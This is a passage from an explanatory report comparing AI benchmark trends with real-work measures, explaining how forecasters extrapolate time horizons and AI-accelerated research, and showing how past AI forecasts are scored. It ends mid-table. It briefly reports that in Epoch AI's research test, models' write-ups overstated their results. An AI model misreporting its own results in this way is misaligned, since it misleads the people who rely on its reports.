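Better models won't remove the other two differences. A client who takes a week to reply will still take a week, and no program can score the choice of a research direction. These differences also affect training, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Even in programming, automatic scoring misses many flaws. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench fixes that passed the tests.

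### An early warning from software developers

METR's 2025 trial was the first well-known sign of a gap between benchmark results and real work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

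Models then had time horizons of up to about an hour, which suggested that AI tools would provide some benefit. But the developers already knew their code, and they spent time checking and correcting the AI's suggestions. The trial tested early-2025 tools with a small group of experts, so it provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), suggests that newer models speed developers up instead, probably by more than the raw data indicate. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR now considers this trial design unreliable, so there is no reliable figure to compare with the 19 percent.

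The developers' mistaken belief is a reason to be careful with surveys. In a November 2026 OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That shows how much the staff value the agents, which may differ from how much faster the agents make them.

### The Remote Labor Index

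*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

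This design replaces automatic scoring with human judgement. It is closer to real work than most benchmarks, but easier than many jobs because it leaves out work that depends on teamwork or discussion with the client.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

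The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the ECI record rose from about 150 to 174. The ECI's formula can be used to compare the two rises on the same scale.

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and scored 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives natural log-odds of ln(0.017/0.983), or −4.06. Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174 and log-odds of −0.35. The log-odds therefore rise by 3.71 over 24 ECI points, a slope of about 0.15 per point, which is between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21. GPT-6 Astra's score can serve as a rough check because the calculation didn't use it.

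| Model | ECI | Remote Labor Index | Score the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% | Used to fit the curve |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 or 169 | About 21% | 17% or 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | Used to fit the curve |

Astra has two predicted scores because its ECI changed. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gave 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI's November newsletter gave 169. The actual score falls between the two predictions, which suggests that freelance work improved about as fast as the index implied. Most of the rise from 21 to 41 percent comes from the steep middle of the curve, so it doesn't show a sudden doubling of ability.

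Three models are too few to establish a curve, and with 240 projects, a score of 41.3 percent is uncertain by about 6 points either way. A client also can't tell from the score which deliverables to accept, so even if four in ten are good enough, somebody still has to look at all ten.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July at several task lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

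A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often coding agents succeed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models are only one possible explanation for the rise. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

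These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If we take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's type of curve through the two points, the 50 percent horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured on METR's tasks.

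At 80 percent success, the task length given by the same curves rises only slightly, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. If the curves are right, agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are much less certain, because success rates in both bands were far below 80 percent and the curves have to be extrapolated to far shorter tasks.

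In its September report, OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the table only because the intern works under human direction, while any task that needed help counts as a failure in the table. Both definitions of success are reasonable, so comparing two companies requires knowing which one each used.

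Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is more cautious in tone. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Google's figures on internal task length make up half the evidence in the best-known critique of benchmark horizons.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In November 2026, Naam compared these internal figures with estimates from benchmarks, which he made by converting the ECI scores of the models in use at each company into METR-style horizons. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as the horizon seen in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the one seen in Google's.

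He also estimated that the best models overall had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His figure for OpenAI is plausible, since 12 minutes is close to the 16 from the curve above.

The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful, because METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50 percent success. If the horizon for 80 percent success is about a fifth as long, as in METR's original data, it is about 5.4 hours. The gap would then be 27-fold for OpenAI and 36-fold for Google. So Naam's smaller ratios agree fairly well with METR's measurements, but the larger ones depend on an extrapolation well above those measurements.

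One of the three objections Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. His conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the index, since he finds ratios of 111 and 114 when he replaces it with the original AI 2027 scenario, a published forecast of very rapid progress. But that scenario is a forecast too, so METR's direct measurements are a better answer to the objection.

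Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam replies that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and calls on it to do so. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its key evidence redacted. But a lead large enough to explain the gap is unlikely, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

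The last objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. This matters most for the 80 percent horizon, because an agent can't succeed on 80 percent of its tasks if more than a fifth are impossible. If exactly a fifth are impossible, leaving them out raises the success rates in the two October bands to 57.5 and 43.8 percent, and the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. That correction is large, but it reduces the roughly 30-fold gap by less than a factor of three.

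A more serious problem is that METR's and OpenAI's task lengths may describe different kinds of workers. METR times people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the project, a task that METR would call ten hours long might be a one-hour task at OpenAI. Dividing the 27-fold and 36-fold gaps by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 1.5-fold to 7-fold.

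Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon should not be read as the length of job a company can delegate without supervision. His claim that real-world progress is far slower than the benchmarks suggest has less support. He compared growth from June to October at 80 percent success, where the estimates are weakest. At 50 percent success, OpenAI's figures from March to October imply growth only modestly slower than METR's.

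### Can models do the research themselves?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of AI research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

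This failure occurred on a task with a clear goal and a measurable result. METR's optimisation tasks share those features, and models match or beat skilled people on them. Automatic scoring alone therefore doesn't make research easy for a model. Models seem to struggle with finding an idea worth testing, although one method is a very small sample.

OpenAI's interviews suggest that this may be changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff also complained about the agents' research judgement. These opinions come from inside the company and are weaker evidence than a test.

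Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and even the newest models fell short of the standard for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. This average shouldn't be read as the share of the job a model can take over, because a report that meets two thirds of the criteria may be useless if the remaining third includes getting the facts right.

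### Which measures to compare, and how large a gap matters

1. Choose a real-work measure that covers the same kind of task as the benchmark. Freelance design projects can't confirm or refute a trend in programming.
2. Match the conditions. Both figures should use the same model, the same success rate and the same rule about human help. For horizons, 50 percent is the safer level, because a few impossible tasks can ruin an 80 percent figure.
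3. Adjust for who set the human times. A gap of up to about 18-fold could come entirely from comparing newcomers with experienced staff.
4. Convert what remains into a delay. Take the base-2 logarithm of the gap and multiply it by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold gap is a delay of about seven months.
5. Repeat the comparison after six months or more. A constant gap only delays a forecast, while a growing one means that its growth rate is wrong.

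The thresholds below are judgement calls based on the figures so far.

| Benchmark trend | Real-work measure | Result that should change a reader's mind |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Remote Labor Index | The ECI record reaches 184 and the best score is still below 60% |
| METR time horizon | Unassisted success by task length inside a company | A gap of more than 20-fold at 50% success, or a real-work doubling time above nine months |
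| Programming benchmarks | Randomised trials, or decisions by project maintainers | Scores keep rising but developers get no faster, or maintainers reject as many repairs as before |
| Research benchmarks | Epoch AI's training-method test | A model achieves more than half of the human gain with a method it has not seen |

The curve fitted to the Remote Labor Index predicts about 77 percent at an ECI of 184. A score below 60 percent would be too low to be sampling error and would suggest that the remaining projects need something the ECI doesn't measure. The nine-month limit is based on METR's pace. If the real-work horizon doubled every nine months, it would fall behind METR's horizon by another factor of two every six months. OpenAI's figures, a 12-fold gap at 50 percent and a doubling time of about five months, are within both limits. Success in the last row would instead be a reason to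 expect faster progress than the benchmarks alone suggest.

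## How forecasters extend the trends

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a measure of capability, a period over which to measure its growth rate, a curve to extend, and an important threshold for AI to cross. The forecaster then has to state how uncertain the date is. Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the horizon trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

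### From a horizon to a date

In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Reaching either threshold takes log₂(threshold in hours / 27) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The table shows the wait in months from November 2026.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 3.6 months at first, then 10% longer each time |
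|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| One work-year | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 17 | 29 |
| 1,000 work-years | 16.2 | 58 | 113 | 29 | 132 |

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest pace, models would reach a horizon of one work-month around September 2027 and one work-year around September 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach those horizons in June 2028 and July 2030.

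If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. All the doublings together then take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. An infinite horizon would mean that the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length that people can do. One argument for such a curve is that a two-year project needs few skills that a one-year project doesn't. Another is that AI may speed up the research that produces the next model. The three curves that start at 3.6 months reach the first threshold less than two months apart, so it won't be clear soon which one is right.

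The choice of period can matter just as much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. At those rates, a 27-hour horizon would reach a work-year in 28, 38 or 43 months. A recent period reflects current training methods but contains few models, while a long one includes methods that developers have since abandoned.

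The next table starts from the 22-month forecast for a work-year and changes one choice at a time.

| Change to the forecast | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 17 |
| METR's human times are 2.3 times too long | 27 |
| The threshold is three work-years | 28 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 29 |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time, with a horizon a fifth as long | 31 |
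| Each doubling takes seven months | 43 |

This forecast depends most on the doubling time. An error in the starting horizon shifts it by only a few months. For thresholds much further away, the shape of the curve matters more, as the row for 1,000 work-years shows.

Switching to a different measure can have an even larger effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50 percent horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years. On that measure, models may have passed the work-month threshold before METR produced its 27-hour figure.

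### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its timelines model extended the time-horizon trend to the point where AI fully automates coding. The model allowed for a doubling time of about four months, faster-than-exponential growth, and the help that AI gives researchers before it can replace them. The scenario placed the full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence within the year.

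That model has no current median because the group replaced it in December 2025. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50 percent likely to have happened. The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

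The newer model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its first main threshold is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach that threshold.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, an 80 percent horizon of 5.4 hours would reach three work-years in 56 months at the old rate, or one work-year in 34 months at the new rate. The faster rate alone shortens the time by 15 months, and the lower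 threshold alone shortens it by 9. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the new rate on METR's data, but Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because of how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

By August the team had called the threshold a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If uplift were 3 and the remainder doubled every six months, the remainder would grow from 2 to 8 in a year, for an uplift of 9. The team's second new method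 uses revenue.

In February 2026, a METR researcher published a model that forecasts when AI research and development will be almost fully automated. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The simplification should make it easier to check, but the two models share a structure, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

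On 5 November 2026, METR published the evidence that has since changed these forecasts most. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers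 the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottlenecks holding progress back. But AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

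Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on attribution, the part of the assessment that matters most for a forecast.

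METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public evidence allows a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration in the public index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two.

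OpenAI's scores offer a rough test of whether coding agents are doubling the pace of progress, because its researchers also use agents heavily. If they were, OpenAI's trend should have steepened again. The score of its best public model rose from 150 on the index in August 2025 to about 174 in November 2026. That is roughly 19 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models in general, or about 1.35 times as fast, which is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but their scores suggest that OpenAI's progress did accelerate, though by less than Anthropic's.

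Unreleased models strengthen the case for Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, could also explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For software progress to run 2.5 times as fast, AI would have to multiply research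 labour by 5.3 if compute for experiments stayed the same, but only by 3 if the company doubled that compute.

Tadepalli estimates that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One could answer that the extra compute is a result of AI, since it is worthwhile only because AI supplies more ideas to test. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep adding chips as easily as it can run a better model.

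### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That factor is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of METR's increase from 1 to 1.9. The same calculation with METR's estimate for all developers gives only about 1.3.

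The team's new threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave this a 50 percent chance before 2029. By November, every member expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

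| Method | What it uses | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which experiments to run, on a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much extra speed each point on the ECI brings | July or December 2027 |
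| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone, assumed strong enough to accelerate | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those runs of the model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these six forecasts depend on Anthropic's figures about itself, so they are not all independent. Staff can also badly misjudge their own speed, as METR found in its 2025 trial with software developers.

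The earliest date is also the least well supported. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026. Filtering discards the runs that failed to predict that speed-up and relies on the rest, which makes sense only if the model was sound and the outcome was unlikely. If the model was wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

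In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test a month later, in which models fell far short of a training method devised by humans. Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones Epoch AI tested, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled.

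1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old growth and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
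3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is consistent with the estimate. But the squaring in the second step magnifies any error in the first. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives about 3 before the last adjustment. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. She concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

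In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, regards METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort even if compute stays fixed, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger, but he has changed his mind least about the second. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible,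 that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

He gives no date and thinks either outcome is still possible. Automating research would speed up progress even without an explosion, and an earlier version of Davidson's essay estimated the speedup at two to three times.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Reinforcement learning may already have delivered its fastest gains. A company that uses 5 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by less than half. Once the share reaches 50 percent, another tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much total compute. Growth in time horizons would then slow unless developers found something else to scale up. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for one more year and then doubled every seven months, they would reach a work-year in July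 2029, ten months later than at the current pace.

The reply is that forecasters have expected this slowdown for some time, and METR's November data don't show it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a stall unlikely because every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve. But a trend that has held so far is little help in predicting when a particular input will run out.

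Training compute may also grow more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in compute and human research staff to slow, even though progress was already behind their scenario. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests the model's jump in capability could be temporary if Anthropic used more compute than the trend predicts.

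METR's finding about training compute weakens this objection but does not remove it. Cotra considers a case in which compute and algorithms each supplied half of the old growth, and the pace of progress has since doubled. If training compute stopped growing, progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as before, provided that algorithms kept improving at the new rate. They might not, since some improvements may appear only when developers train at a larger scale.

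In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast AI has effects. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. They also see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

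Supporters of the shorter timelines can accept nearly all of this, because their thresholds concern what AI can do. A model could be able to automate all white-collar work years before most offices allow it. AI companies, unlike most institutions, can also adopt their own tools within days. Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

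The gap between tasks with clear answers and open-ended ones is a more direct reason to doubt the forecast dates. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, but choosing a research direction is open-ended. If research judgement improves much more slowly than coding, AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still have to decide what is worth testing.

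### Why the forecasts rest on software

None of these forecasts uses translation, vision or game scores directly. Such scores can affect a forecast only through a combined index such as the ECI, which includes few of them. Revenue may reflect what customers pay for translation or image analysis, but it doesn't measure how well the models do those tasks.

Software dominates partly because its results are easy to check and AI companies record how their own engineers use the tools, while nobody has comparable records for work such as how long it takes to translate a novel well.

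AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, so forecasters estimate when AI will be able to do that work and assume that the automated researchers will then develop whatever capabilities are still missing. Under that assumption, the forecast date stays the same even if a model can't read an analogue clock or translates better than any professional.

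## How to score past forecasts

The AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Readers deciding how much to trust that forecast will want to know how earlier ones turned out. Many earlier forecasts are too vague to check, and people can disagree about what happened even when a forecast was precise.

### From a prediction to a score

A forecast that others can score has fixed wording, a date, a probability and a specified measurement that will settle it. An example is a 70 percent chance that, in the official WMT results for 2027, some machine ranks above the human reference in more than half of the language pairs that have one. "AI will soon translate as well as people" can never be proved wrong, because its author can always stretch "soon" or pick better translators. The measurement used to score a forecast also has to stay the same until the forecast's date,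 but AI benchmarks often change.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) graded the answers in February 2023, rounding each forecast down to 10, 50 or 90 percent. Five of the tasks show how the score works.

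| Task | Chance by the cut-off date | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into groups | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The average is 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50 percent every time, and one confident mistake accounts for most of it.

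The researchers scored 0.21 across all 32 tasks. They had expected about nine to be done by then, and Levermore counted ten. Their score would have worsened to 0.27 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put them 1.5 times closer, so they judged the overall pace well. But a forecaster who gave every task a 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers had some idea which tasks would come first, since shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. That wasn't enough to beat the constant guess, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31 percent was the right one.

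Scores also depend on the grader's judgement. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, counted the translation task as done after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Grading it that way would raise the researchers' score from 0.21 to about 0.235. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI had mastered the strategy game StarCraft 2, but either answer gives the same score because the forecast was 50 percent.

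### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger version of the survey, conducted in October 2023. It had 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents expected six of the tasks to take more than ten years, none of them in translation, image recognition or game playing.

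The paper plots the date for each task in a chart but doesn't list the years, so the table below uses the medians from the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks. Alexander lists those medians in full in *Through a Glass Darkly*. On the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 2023 survey's dates were one year earlier on average.

| Task | Median date in 2022 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2027 | Met by 2025, when machines often outscored professional translators at WMT |
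| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 2032 | Open |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into groups | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2027 | In doubt |
| Turn a short video into a 3D scene and show it from a new angle | 2027 | In doubt |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2025 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but not the champions |
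| Match a novice at any new computer game within ten minutes | 2032 | Partly met in 2026 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2027 | In doubt |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2031 | Met in 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2027 | Met in 2019 |

Several outcomes depend on how one reads the question. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, whose games take people about seven minutes. But the survey's wording also covers "difficult" games, and ARC-AGI-3's are small and turn-based. In *Atari early*, AI Impacts took "all Atari games" to mean only games for the Atari 2600 console, and thought the task was probably already feasible. Levermore and Alexander both marked it as not done. Alexander dates the 3D task to 2021 in his first table but lists it as still open in his second.

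The tasks that involve a new language or a new object are also hard to test fairly, because the language or object must appear nowhere in the model's training data, and outsiders can't check that data.

The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. One task was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, perhaps 50,000. Graders can confirm that a task is feasible once somebody does it, but they can't confirm that one is infeasible, because a laboratory might be able to do it and never try. Levermore counted only public achievements, which makes progress look slower than it was by the survey's definition.

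Grading forecasts before most of their dates have passed creates the opposite bias. Most of the dates in the table are 2027 or later, so by December 2026 few tasks could have been completed later than forecast, though any of them could have been completed early. Counting how many were early and how many were late would therefore make almost any forecaster look too cautious. A fairer check would compare the number of tasks completed so far with the number expected by now based on the respondents' probabilities.

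Even so, the 2022 forecasts were poor. Respondents predicted that AI would accomplish the poker task in 2027, although an AI system called Pluribus had already beaten professionals in 2019.

Alexander suggests that many respondents give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as much as it would have if respondents had always placed it the same number of years away.

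The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when AI would have a given chance of being able to do a task, and the other half what the chance would be by a given year. For AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Anyone who scores "the experts' forecast" has to say which form of the question it came from.

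### Contests on benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked with less dispute. In August 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores for June 2022 and later years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent at the end of that month. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the best score was 67.6 percent.

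The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison between specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later calculated the probability each group had given to AI results as high as those achieved by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
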